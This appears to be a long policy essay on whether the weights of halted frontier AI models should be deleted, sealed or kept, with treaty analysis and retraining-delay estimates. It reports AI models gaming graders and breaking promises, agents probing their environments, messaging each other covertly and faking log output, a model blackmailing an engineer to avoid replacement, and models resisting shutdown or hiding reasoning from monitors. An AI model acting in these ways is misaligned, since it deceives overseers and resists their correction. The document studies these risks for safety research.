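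The first argument is strong for published models but weak for the models most likely to be at issue in a halt. A frontier developer's newest checkpoint is usually unpublished, and all known copies may be on machines belonging to the developer and its suppliers. Deleting or sealing those copies might be difficult, but it would not be pointless, because the public doesn't already have the model. The second argument is weaker now, since Astra's Critical rating concerns a danger that comes from running the model. A treaty signed now could reasonably accept the published models, as MIRI does, and set separate rules for unpublished ones above a certain capability level.

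### Who could stop a run, and who would hold the checkpoint

The draft creates an inspectorate called the Coalition Technical Body for training runs that need monitoring. Before a run starts, a country must give the inspectorate the training code, the training data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. The inspectorate can demand checkpoints during the run, as well as the final model. If it sees worrying abilities or behaviour, it can order a pause in that run, or in a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe to continue.

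The treaty's Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, supervises the inspectorate, and each member can veto the inspectorate's decisions. Either country can therefore prevent a monitored run from starting, but apparently either can also overturn an order to pause one. In a joint laboratory where stopping is supposed to be easier than proceeding, the members would want to exempt pause orders from the veto, at least for the first few weeks.

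The inspectorate can demand checkpoints, which gives it a copy of the weights while the developer keeps the original. It can test the model at its own facilities or in monitored data centres, mainly to learn whether the treaty's limits need changing, and it can exempt safety evaluations from the training limits. Other countries get no access to a model they did not train unless its owner agrees. Hardly any other text allows outsiders to study a paused model in this way. However, keeping a second copy gives thieves another place to steal the weights from. The draft requires the inspectorate to have robust security but leaves the details of monitoring to an annex that nobody has written yet.

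### A duty to destroy chips, but not weights

None of the draft's fifteen articles requires anyone to destroy weights, even those from an illegal run. A country that discovers a run above the limits must report it and halt it, and the run may resume only with the inspectorate's approval. The country may keep whatever the run produced before the halt, but the Executive Council can respond to a violation with extra monitoring, a demand to give up hardware, or a call for sanctions.

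The rules for chips are much stricter. Governments must register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. Inspectors must oversee the destruction of broken or surplus chips, and the country must submit a certificate each time. A country that leaves the treaty must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over its larger chip clusters and "ASI-enabling assets" (ASI means artificial superintelligence) or make them permanently unusable.

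The draft does not define "ASI-enabling assets". Its one example is equipment for making advanced chips, but a government could argue that a frontier model's weights also qualify. The same phrase appears in the article on "protective actions", which permits sabotage by hacking and, as a last resort, military force against a country that is trying to build superintelligence. Those actions must end once inspectors have verified the surrender or destruction of the chips or other assets. A country under this pressure might be made to destroy its weights, but only if others interpreted the vague phrase to include them. If the members want a duty to delete weights, they should put it in the treaty and name the models. Scher and colleagues cite a good precedent, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which listed the ships to be scrapped by name.

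Their preference for controlling chips makes sense because inspectors can count chips and see large data centres from satellites, while a copy of the weights fits on a portable drive. But a country that keeps both its best weights and its chips can resume training simply by breaking the rules. The draft acknowledges that leaving chips intact may allow a quick breakout, and it relies on monitoring and the threat of enforcement to prevent one.

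| Text | Status | What happens to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 2.2 | Replaced in February 2026 | Deletion if the company could not secure them |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | In force from July 2026 | No rule |
| OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks, 2025 versions | Company policies | No rule, so the developer keeps them |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | The developer stops running the model but may keep the files |
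| EU AI Act | Law | The provider takes the model off the market but may keep the files |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill from September 2026 | Depends on whether the ban covers stored copies |
| FTC orders | Binding on the companies concerned | Deletion, as a penalty for misusing data |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Proposal | Close to a freeze, with up to 10^23 FLOP of training per run |

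### The missing option

Two of the texts come close to sealed retention. Anthropic's isolated network would have protected the weights from outsiders, but the company itself could still have accessed them. MIRI's inspectorate would receive a copy of a checkpoint, and it and the developer could each run their copy without the other's involvement.

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, published by MIRI four months before its November draft treaty, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list the tools governments would need for a halt. They want a halt to be reversible once AI is safe, and they do not list deletion as a tool, even in the appendix on emergencies. For weights, they call for security against theft, limits on publication, and "structured access", in which a restricted group of people can use a model under controlled conditions. They consider limits on access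 and publication essential to most plans for a halt, because nobody can control a model once it has spread. Yet the draft treaty does not require members to secure the weights they hold, so a government could comply with every limit on training and still have a frontier model stolen.

Barnett and colleagues also list models that run only on particular hardware. If several countries controlled that hardware together, none of them could use a stolen or secretly copied file without the others' cooperation. Sealed retention is mostly meant to prevent such use. They rate this technology's readiness as low, the lowest grade, which they give to tools that lack a working prototype or have important details still undefined. Models that resist fine-tuning get the same grade. Security for weights gets a medium grade, meaning it still needs significant work before governments could rely on it. Structured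 access gets the highest grade, but it depends on trusting whoever runs the server.

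## What is lost if the model is deleted?

Researchers can never run another experiment on a deleted model. Its logs, code and any published results can survive, and much safety research uses other models, so the size of the loss depends on what researchers still want to find out. They lose most if they want to know how this particular model came to behave as it does, and less if they want a capable research assistant, since other models can do much of that work. Sealed retention would keep open the option of studying the model later, but nobody could use it as an assistant while it was sealed.

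### Four checkpoints from one run

The clearest example of research that needed stored weights comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) examines whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to please its grader, the automated process that scores its work. Such "reward-seeking" is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model seeking the grader's approval behaves exactly like one that is trying to do what the developers want. Telling the model in its instructions what the grader prefers doesn't help much, because a capable model may recognise the test.

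The researchers therefore changed what the model believed. They took two copies of the same checkpoint and fine-tuned each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In the first copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite style. The second copy's documents swapped the two preferences. None of the documents described how an AI model behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. If R is the share of answers written in the first style, the measure is:

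gap = R(grader prefers it, leadership opposes it) − R(grader opposes it, leadership prefers it)

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader. For the style tests, the study converts each R to log-odds, ln(R/(1−R)), before subtracting. Otherwise the gap would be small for any style that the model uses almost always or almost never.

Højmark and colleagues applied this test to four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run was meant to increase the model's abilities and included no safety training. They tested three aspects of coding style and set four parties against each other in pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, fictional European regulations. This took 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, 144 in all.

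On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever party it was set against. The gap between two parties other than the grader changed comparatively little. But the trend was uneven across the four main sets of tasks, with a pronounced rise in two and mixed results in the other two.

The team then repeated the experiment with honesty instead of coding style. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its task only by breaking that promise. Some copies had learned that the grader rewarded finished tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others had learned the reverse.

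| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finished tasks | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted. This is a problem for testing finished models, because good behaviour may only mean that the model expects the testers to reward it.

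The evidence comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the fine-tuning may have changed the models in ways the team did not measure. Still, nobody could have obtained it from logs, which don't record what a model would have done if it had believed something else. Each measurement began with training a fresh copy of a stored checkpoint. A 2025 study of training against scheming (the covert pursuit of goals that the developers don't share) had also used the earliest and latest of the four checkpoints. The researchers could test them again with a new method because OpenAI had kept the files. If it had kept only the final version of o3, they could not have found the trend.

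Part of the study did not need o3. To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained versions of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, to please a known party, and the test usually identified the right one. They also tested two published models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until the models cheated by editing the tests. That training raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. So published models are enough to show that this kind of training can produce reward-seeking. But the two results differ so much that neither would have helped much in predicting how strong the effect was in o3.

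The case for keeping a model is strong for research of this kind, and it covers some intermediate checkpoints as well as the final one. Sealed retention would keep such research possible, but the parties holding the keys would have to agree to unseal several checkpoints and let researchers train dozens of copies, which is a lot to ask during a halt.

### What OpenAI learned from the logs

Another investigation shows how much can be learned without the weights. After OpenAI quarantined the research model behind July's break-in at Hugging Face, it reviewed the model's training records. According to its technical report, OpenAI examined millions of stored attempts at tasks by this and other models. It relied heavily on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

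The review found that cheating had increased over the training runs that led to the incident. In one of those runs, the model also probed the systems around its tasks more and more often. Some of these attempts earned high scores, so the training algorithm reinforced them. In one example, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software found a way to reach the original, copied it, and was rewarded.

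Agents that should have been working separately had also learned to leave each other messages. The overall rate of this contact stayed fairly steady during the run, but serious cases, such as sharing data with another agent, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the behavior came from legitimate training in which agents worked together through an official tool.

Impossible tasks made things worse. The cybersecurity test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that reward a model for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

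OpenAI could have deleted the model's weights in July and still learned all of this, as long as it kept the logs. An order to delete the weights but keep the logs would therefore harm research much less than an order to delete everything from the run.

However, logs have weaknesses too. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a Redwood researcher, found that agents had faked the recorded output of some commands in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. All the cases it found were small experiments. OpenAI's technical report states that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that OpenAI's graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless the two describe different records. Either way, the agents were trying to falsify the evidence that investigators would need if the weights were deleted.

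Logs also can't show whether an explanation is right. To find out whether training with the official tool led to the unauthorised messages, researchers would have to train two versions of a model, one with the tool and one without it, ideally starting from a checkpoint saved before the behaviour appeared.

### Investigating an accident without the model

The outside investigators could not run the quarantined model. OpenAI (2026) had announced on 28 July that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted it from research access. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't use the model either. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board.

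They reconstructed in detail what the agents had done and how the agents had justified it to themselves. The agreed scope left out how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The second question is very hard to answer without running the model in those circumstances. On 28 July, METR had published a proposal for outside investigations of incidents like this one. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

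Investigators may also need the model to show that an alarming action had a benign explanation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that such an action should start an investigation, because researchers who looked into similar cases have mostly found benign explanations. A model may have caused harm through a lack of ability, for instance by misunderstanding what it was doing. Investigators can test this by changing one condition at a time and running the model again.

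OpenAI did something like this after the incident. It built a test to measure how often a model attacks the surrounding systems during the same cybersecurity tasks. When it added the instructions and software that accompany ChatGPT, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100. Presumably it used other models, since the quarantined one was closed to research. The result, which nobody could have obtained from the original logs, suggests that the conditions of the July test contributed a great deal to the behaviour.

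Courts may need the model too. American courts can penalise a party that destroys electronic evidence it had a duty to keep. In May 2025, a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, in the copyright case in which *The New York Times* asked for the destruction of GPT models. If a model causes damage, the people harmed and the developer may dispute whether the developer could have foreseen it, and an expert for either side would probably want to run the model.

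This is a strong reason to keep a model that has been involved in an accident, and a weak one for a model that has done nothing unusual. Sealed retention suits this purpose well. The parties could record a digital fingerprint of the files when they seal them, so that a court could later check that nobody had altered them. The drawback is that investigators learn fastest in the first weeks, and a seal that takes months to open would leave them with only the logs during that time.

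### Reasoning that nobody can read

OpenAI's review of its logs worked because the quarantined model wrote down so much of what it was doing, and later models may write down less. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined what makes written reasoning more or less useful to a monitor, meaning a person or program that reads it to catch misbehaviour. Its two indirect measures were how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning and how well it can control what its written reasoning contains.

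Different parts of the development process affected each measure. Models were better at reasoning silently if their base versions had lower perplexity, meaning they predicted text better. Some changes to a model's architecture also improved silent reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models could increase a model's control over what it wrote. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link between perplexity and silent reasoning.

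A released model already shows signs of this. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's safety documentation for Astra, which reports that when the model misbehaves, its written reasoning contains less incriminating information than that of earlier models.

An older or smaller model is a poor stand-in for testing whether a monitor would catch a halted model misbehaving, because the stand-in would probably write down more of its reasoning and make the monitor look better than it is. Saved checkpoints would let researchers find when in training a model's reasoning became hard to read, and perhaps resume from an earlier checkpoint. The older models are worth keeping too, because researchers need them for comparison to measure how much readability has declined, and they can't run new tests on deleted models.

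These findings also weaken the case for deleting the weights and keeping the logs. If new models write down less of what leads them to act, investigators will learn less from each generation's logs and will have to rely more on running the model and examining its internals. But the study measured only what models are able to do. A model that can hide its reasoning may never do so, and researchers would need the model itself to find out.

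### What small open models can teach

Plenty of safety research needs no frontier model. An impressive example is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a project from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. It used AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known faults in small published models with about 2 to 7 billion weights. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

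For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote it up and trained the small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program then scored the result on three to five safety tests. For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

share = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

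The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which falls to zero if even one test shows no improvement. This discouraged them from focusing on one test and ignoring the others. The evaluator also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and the researchers kept another safety test hidden from the agents.

The agents' top-ranked method improved the score on the hidden test for all ten faults. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the ones they were developed on. In a separate week-long experiment, agents reduced all ten faults together in published models of 32 and 72 billion weights.

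Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. The comparison favours the agents because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150, so the agents could afford to try many more ideas.

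A group that had to delete a frontier model could do all of this work without it. The methods are probably the part most likely to carry over to larger models, since they address faults that many models share and have kept working through some increase in model size. But a model with a trillion weights is about 14 times as large as the largest one in the week-long experiment. Frontier models have also gone through far more reinforcement learning, which is what changed o3's behaviour.

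Chen and colleagues made one early attempt to close this gap, which required a saved frontier checkpoint. They had Claude Sonnet 5 design training for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the checkpoint came close to the alignment scores of the version Anthropic released. The result covers only the ten faults, so it doesn't show that the checkpoint was as well aligned overall. But this is the study's most useful result for anyone who wants to repair a frontier model, and outsiders could not have produced it.

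Large published models such as Kimi K2.5 can fill some of the gap between small models and the frontier. Researchers can use them to study the effects of size and to develop methods for use elsewhere. They need the halted model itself to find out what it can do, whether a repair has worked on it, and how it reacts to situations that nobody tested before the halt. They also need it to study behaviour that first appears at its level of ability.

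### Putting the halted model to work

Some people want to keep a halted model because it could do safety research itself. The idea goes back at least to 2023, when Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, set out to build an automated alignment researcher. A halt makes the idea more attractive because human researchers have limited time, and thousands of copies of a capable model could get much more done before the halt ends. If the halt is worldwide, the newest halted model may be the most capable worker anyone has for years.

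MIRI objects that early systems may not be able to produce the insights needed to align a superintelligence. It adds that even if they could, people would have good reason to trust their answers only if they had already solved much of the alignment problem.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes three ways automated alignment research could go wrong. A model with hidden aims could sabotage the research. The humans and the AI could fail to find a solution but know that they had failed. Or the research could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither noticed. The paper concentrates on undetected errors, which could happen even if the model had no bad intentions, because many alignment tasks have no clear test of success. During a halt, such an error could lead governments to resume training too early.

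One reply is to give the models only work that can be checked. The ten faults that Chen and colleagues studied all had public tests, and the researchers added a hidden test and had a monitor inspect the agents' code. The monitor ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it may have shared some of their blind spots. The researchers monitored 1,601 of the agents' runs and excluded the 2.4% in which they detected cheating. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and others had concealed a step that broke the rules. Checking works well for known, measurable faults, but it doesn't help much with the harder question that worries MIRI, which is how to control systems more capable than any that exist.

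Another reply is to keep humans in charge and use the AI as an assistant. METR's investigation is a realistic trial of this, because its staff had to leave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the break-in. METR writes that it could not have done a similar investigation in the available time without AI help. But these agents made mistakes that the staff missed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were investigating. METR could not rule out that some of the AI's analysis was deliberately misleading.

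Anyone who wants to use the halted model also has to explain why another model wouldn't do. Chen and colleagues' agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, and METR's ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. If a halt leaves models like these in service, deleting a newer one loses only the research it could have done beyond theirs. That could be a lot if the newer model is much better at research, but it is far less than the total value of AI labour. And if the developer halted the model because it deceived people or broke out of its test environment, it is among the worst choices for safety research.

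The labour argument is therefore fairly strong for a well-behaved model caught in a general halt, and weak for one that caused the halt. In either case, keeping the weights sealed doesn't provide the labour, because thousands of copies can do research only if the developer or someone else runs the model heavily for months. That is hard to tell apart from ordinary internal use.

### Preservation promises and the model's own interests

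In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it used significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record any preferences the model expressed, but not to act on them. Its reasons were that some users value particular models, researchers can still learn from old ones, models facing replacement had behaved badly in tests, and models might have interests of their own.

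For about three months, Anthropic had both this promise and the deletion clause in its safety policy. The promise is useful to researchers, but it gives outsiders no right to use the stored models. It also doesn't cover a model that Anthropic halts before releasing it or using it much, which is likely in a training halt.

One argument for keeping the weights is that the model might have interests of its own. Nobody knows whether any AI system has experiences, or anything else that would make its treatment matter for its own sake, but some philosophers consider it a realistic possibility for current or near-future systems. If a halted model did have interests, deleting it might wrong it in a way nobody could put right, and storing the weights is a cheap precaution against that.

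It is unclear whether a model has interests that deletion could harm. Its statements about wanting to survive are weak evidence, because it learned to talk from human writing and its developers then trained it further on how to talk about itself. If there are interests, it is also unclear what has them. One set of weights can serve thousands of separate conversations at once, and a training run may leave a hundred checkpoints that differ only slightly. People who think each conversation matters would want to store very different things from people who think each checkpoint does.

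On its own, the argument favors storage over deletion when storage is safe, but it is too speculative to outweigh a serious danger that someone will steal and misuse the weights. Sealed retention would satisfy most versions of the argument, since people could run the model again if they later decided they owed it something. The model presumably has no experiences while it isn't running.

### A model that expects deletion

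Safety is another reason to promise not to delete models. A system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid destruction, because it can't pursue the goal once it's destroyed. In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in a fictional office where the model learned that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In one version of the test, the model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of trials. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, so the figure is weak evidence of how often this would happen in normal use.

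A deletion rule could affect a model's behavior only before a halt, because a model can't resist anything once its developer has stopped running it. Models learn from public text, which will include the rules for halts. A model that had learned that dangerous models get deleted might hide its abilities during the tests that could trigger a halt. Højmark and colleagues describe a related possibility, in which a model pleases its graders to avoid modification and protect some other aim. A rule that weights be kept under seal instead of deleted would give a model less reason to hide its abilities.

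Promising to store a model's weights might not change its behaviour much. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research found that some frontier models interfered with a shutdown mechanism when they had unfinished tasks. If a model resists because it wants to complete its work, the promise doesn't remove the reason. A model that wants influence in the world would have little use for an encrypted copy of itself unless it expected someone to decrypt it. The model would also have to believe the promise, and it has no way to check what happens to its files. Developers could test whether such promises change behaviour by adapting the method used on o3. They could teach one copy of a model that its developer deletes halted models and another that it stores them, then compare how openly each reveals dangerous abilities.

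## How much time does deletion buy?

Deleting a halted model delays anyone who wants to train it again, because they have to repeat the work. If a very large run on 100,000 chips is nine tenths complete, repeating it to that point on those chips takes more than four months. The same work would take about nine days in the largest data centre known today, and better training methods shorten the delay every year. Deletion gains far more time if governments also limit chips and research, and it matters most when the model is finished and dangerous to run.

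### Calculating the delay

The time a developer needs to complete a training run is

restart time = C / (N × s × u)

where C is the remaining computation in FLOP, N is the number of chips, s is each chip's top speed in FLOP per second, and u is the share of that speed the run achieves. That share is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

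Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives a figure of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run it knows of. If a developer had 100,000 chips of the same class as NVIDIA's H100, each with a top speed of 990 trillion FLOP per second, and achieved 40% of that speed, the chips would together perform about 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second. A 5 × 10^26 FLOP run would then take about 146 days from scratch, or about 15 days from a checkpoint saved at 90%, so deleting the checkpoint would delay the developer by about 131 days.

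More generally, the delay from deletion equals the full length of the run multiplied by the share already complete. Deletion adds 73 days if the halt comes halfway through, and only 15 if it comes at 10%. This assumes that no earlier checkpoint survives. If someone still has a copy saved at 80%, deleting the 90% version adds 15 days.

The number of chips matters as much as the stage of the run:

| H100-class chips | From scratch | From a 90% checkpoint | Gained by deleting at 90% | Gained by deleting at 50% |
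|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,461 days | 146 days | 1,315 days | 731 days |
| 100,000 | 146 days | 15 days | 131 days | 73 days |
| 500,000 | 29 days | 3 days | 26 days | 15 days |
| 1,500,000 | 10 days | 1 day | 9 days | 5 days |

The last row is for a data centre roughly the size of Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest listed in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, enough to do the whole run in about four days. These times are best cases for the developer. It would have to stop using the data centre for anything else, and it would probably achieve less than 40% of the chips' top speed with so many of them working on one model.

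Real frontier runs have mostly taken about three months. Epoch AI lists 95 days for GPT-4, 100 for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 89 for the largest Llama 3.1 model and 90 for Grok 3. Grok 3 used 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The formula gives 102 days for that much computation on 100,000 chips, compared with the actual 90, so the assumptions look reasonable. Grok 3 also used about 17 times as much computation as GPT-4 in slightly less time, because developers buy larger clusters as their runs grow. LG's EXAONE 4.0 took 133 days with less than 1% of Grok 3's computation.

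Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months are inefficient, because the developer would do better to start later with improved methods and chips. Deleting a nearly finished model would therefore delay a well-equipped developer by perhaps three to nine months, however large the model is. The delay would be shorter for a developer that has acquired more chips since the original run.

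### How better methods shrink the delay

The 146 days assume that the developer repeats the run with its old methods. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation, which they call algorithmic progress, although some of it comes from better training data. If the computation needed falls by a factor of g each year, the time from scratch after t years is

146 days / g^t

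If the time needed to train the model from scratch falls by a factor of three each year, it drops from 146 days to 49 after one year and 16 after two. Finishing from the old checkpoint would still take about 15 days if its owner gained nothing from the new methods. The delay that deletion adds therefore falls from 131 days to 34 after one year and less than two days after two years.

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, which used data from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pre-training. Most newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 38 tests to place 179 models on one scale of ability. Its main estimate is a sixfold fall each year.

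MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given level of ability with less computation than any earlier model. The computation needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, depending on how the author averaged the trends. Taking other evidence into account, the author expects it to fall by a factor of about 20 in the coming year, with a range from 2 to 200.

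Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models and found that progress shared across the industry cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5 a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) reviews the field's estimates and gives an overall estimate of a factor of about 10 a year, with a likely range from 2 to 50.

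| Estimate | Yearly reduction | From scratch after one year | From scratch after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2024 paper | 3 times | 49 days | 16 days |
| Mertens and colleagues | About 3.5 times | 42 days | 12 days |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 24 days | 4 days |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 15 days | 1.5 days |
| MIRI | 20 times | 7 days | 9 hours |

A more recent paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), cites a rate of 3.22 a year for a slightly different quantity. This rate measures how fast the price of running published models falls for a fixed score on hard science questions, after adjusting for cheaper chips.

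The higher estimates may fit a deleted model better. MIRI distinguishes progress at the frontier from "catch-up" progress, which reduces the computation needed to match an existing model. Retraining a deleted model is catching up, because someone has already reached that level. Mertens and colleagues found a similar difference. They attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to computation, but the least computation any major developer used to reach a modest fixed score on a broad knowledge test fell 50-fold during the period they studied.

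Algorithmic progress may also be slower during a halt. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes, the move to the transformer (the network design behind today's models) and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Both save more computation in larger runs, so some of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas may come from developers spending more on computation each year. If so, a halt that keeps runs small would slow algorithmic progress too. The evidence is weak because it extends results from small experiments to runs at least 100,000 times larger.

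Another reason is that some catch-up depends on stronger models. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs. Epoch AI mentions an early case where the small model kept 97% of the larger one's abilities with about 3% of the training computation. Deleting a frontier model prevents developers from distilling it, provided nobody has saved enough of its outputs, but they could still distill a comparable model if one were in service. One probably would be, since Epoch AI has projected about 30 publicly known models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027.

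A threefold yearly fall is therefore a cautious assumption if one laboratory halts while the rest of the industry continues, but it could be too high for a strict worldwide halt.

### Chips and research matter more than the files

Retraining also gets faster as developers acquire more chips. According to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If a developer's cluster grew at that rate and its methods improved threefold in a year, the 146 days needed to retrain the deleted model would shrink to about 15, which is as long as the developer would have needed to finish the checkpoint on the day of the halt.

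With a limit on computation, the same deletion could delay the model's re-creation by years instead of months. MIRI's draft treaty would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and the example run is 500 times that size. Nobody could lawfully recreate the model until training methods had become 500 times more efficient. This would take 5.7 years if efficiency improved threefold each year, 2.7 years at tenfold and 2.1 years at twentyfold.

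Those figures also show why a limit on training needs limits on research. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments would probably need some research restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months. Without them, any fixed limit loosens over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example in which a threefold yearly improvement reduces the chips needed for a model from 10,000 H100s in 2022 to about 1,000 two years later. Inspectors would therefore have to look for smaller and smaller clusters.

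Restricting human researchers may not be enough, because existing models can improve training methods. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports on 153 attempts by 18 models to improve the training of a small language model without human help. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, closed 81.7% of the gap to the human record. Methods that help a small model often fail on a large one, so this result falls short of improving a frontier training run. But if a halt stops training and leaves such models in service, they could still do a large amount of research.

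Removing the chips would cause a longer delay than deleting the weights. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. A country that had given up its largest data centres would need that long to replace them, while a country that still had its chips could repeat the example run in 131 days.

### What else would have to go

To cause a long delay, deletion would have to extend beyond the final weights, starting with the earlier checkpoints, since any that remained would shorten a repeat of the training run. It would also have to cover the cleaned training data, the code, the run's settings and any large store of the model's answers.

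The results of past experiments may be the most valuable records. AI companies spend heavily on experiments to find the best training recipe before they commit to a large run, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the checks before one large run now use as much computation as training a model did 18 months earlier, according to *18个月前整个OpenAI的算力，如今只够训练一次*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The computation used in training runs grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, the checks would use about an eleventh as much computation as the run itself, or 13 days in the example. A developer that deletes its weights but keeps its notes can skip these checks.

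A bad recipe can have a much larger effect than that. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers of smaller models needed up to 61 times as much computation as others for the same performance. Even within one company, the most efficient models were about 41 times as efficient as the least efficient. If a developer that lost its recipe needed only three times as much computation, the 146 days would become 438.

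But a recipe is much harder to destroy than a file. The engineers remember most of it, and rivals have probably found many of the same methods. Safety researchers also need some of these records, such as the training logs that OpenAI reviewed after July's break-in.

### A kept model may need no restart

So far the question has been how soon someone could finish an interrupted training run. But a model that is 90% trained already has most of its abilities, and a finished one needs no further training. Whoever has the weights can run the model as it is, or improve it cheaply through post-training, better tools or more computation for each answer.

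In Prime Intellect's 2026 results, Claude Fable 5 had closed about 40% of the gap to the human record after 24 hours, and twice as much after 8.7 days. Tools may matter as well. The Chinese model Kimi K3 closed 52.2% of the gap with one set of software for running agents and 45.8% with another. Those are the best results from each setup, so chance may explain some of the difference.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, from August 2025, measured a larger change. Reinforcement learning teaches reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimated that an ordinary model would have needed around ten times as much pre-training to match their scores in science and mathematics, while the reasoning training had probably added less than 20% to the computation. For Claude models, Epoch AI could separate the effect of the training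 from the effect of letting the model think for longer, and each accounted for about half of the gain.

In the example, a 20% addition would take 29 days on the 100,000 chips, while ten times the pre-training would take four years. The tenfold figure is rough. Individual estimates for the Claude models range from 1 to 100, and about a tenth of the tests Epoch AI looked at showed almost no improvement. Most finished frontier models have already had this training, so they have less left to gain. A model halted near the end of pre-training has not had it, so its test scores could greatly understate how capable it would be after a month of this training.

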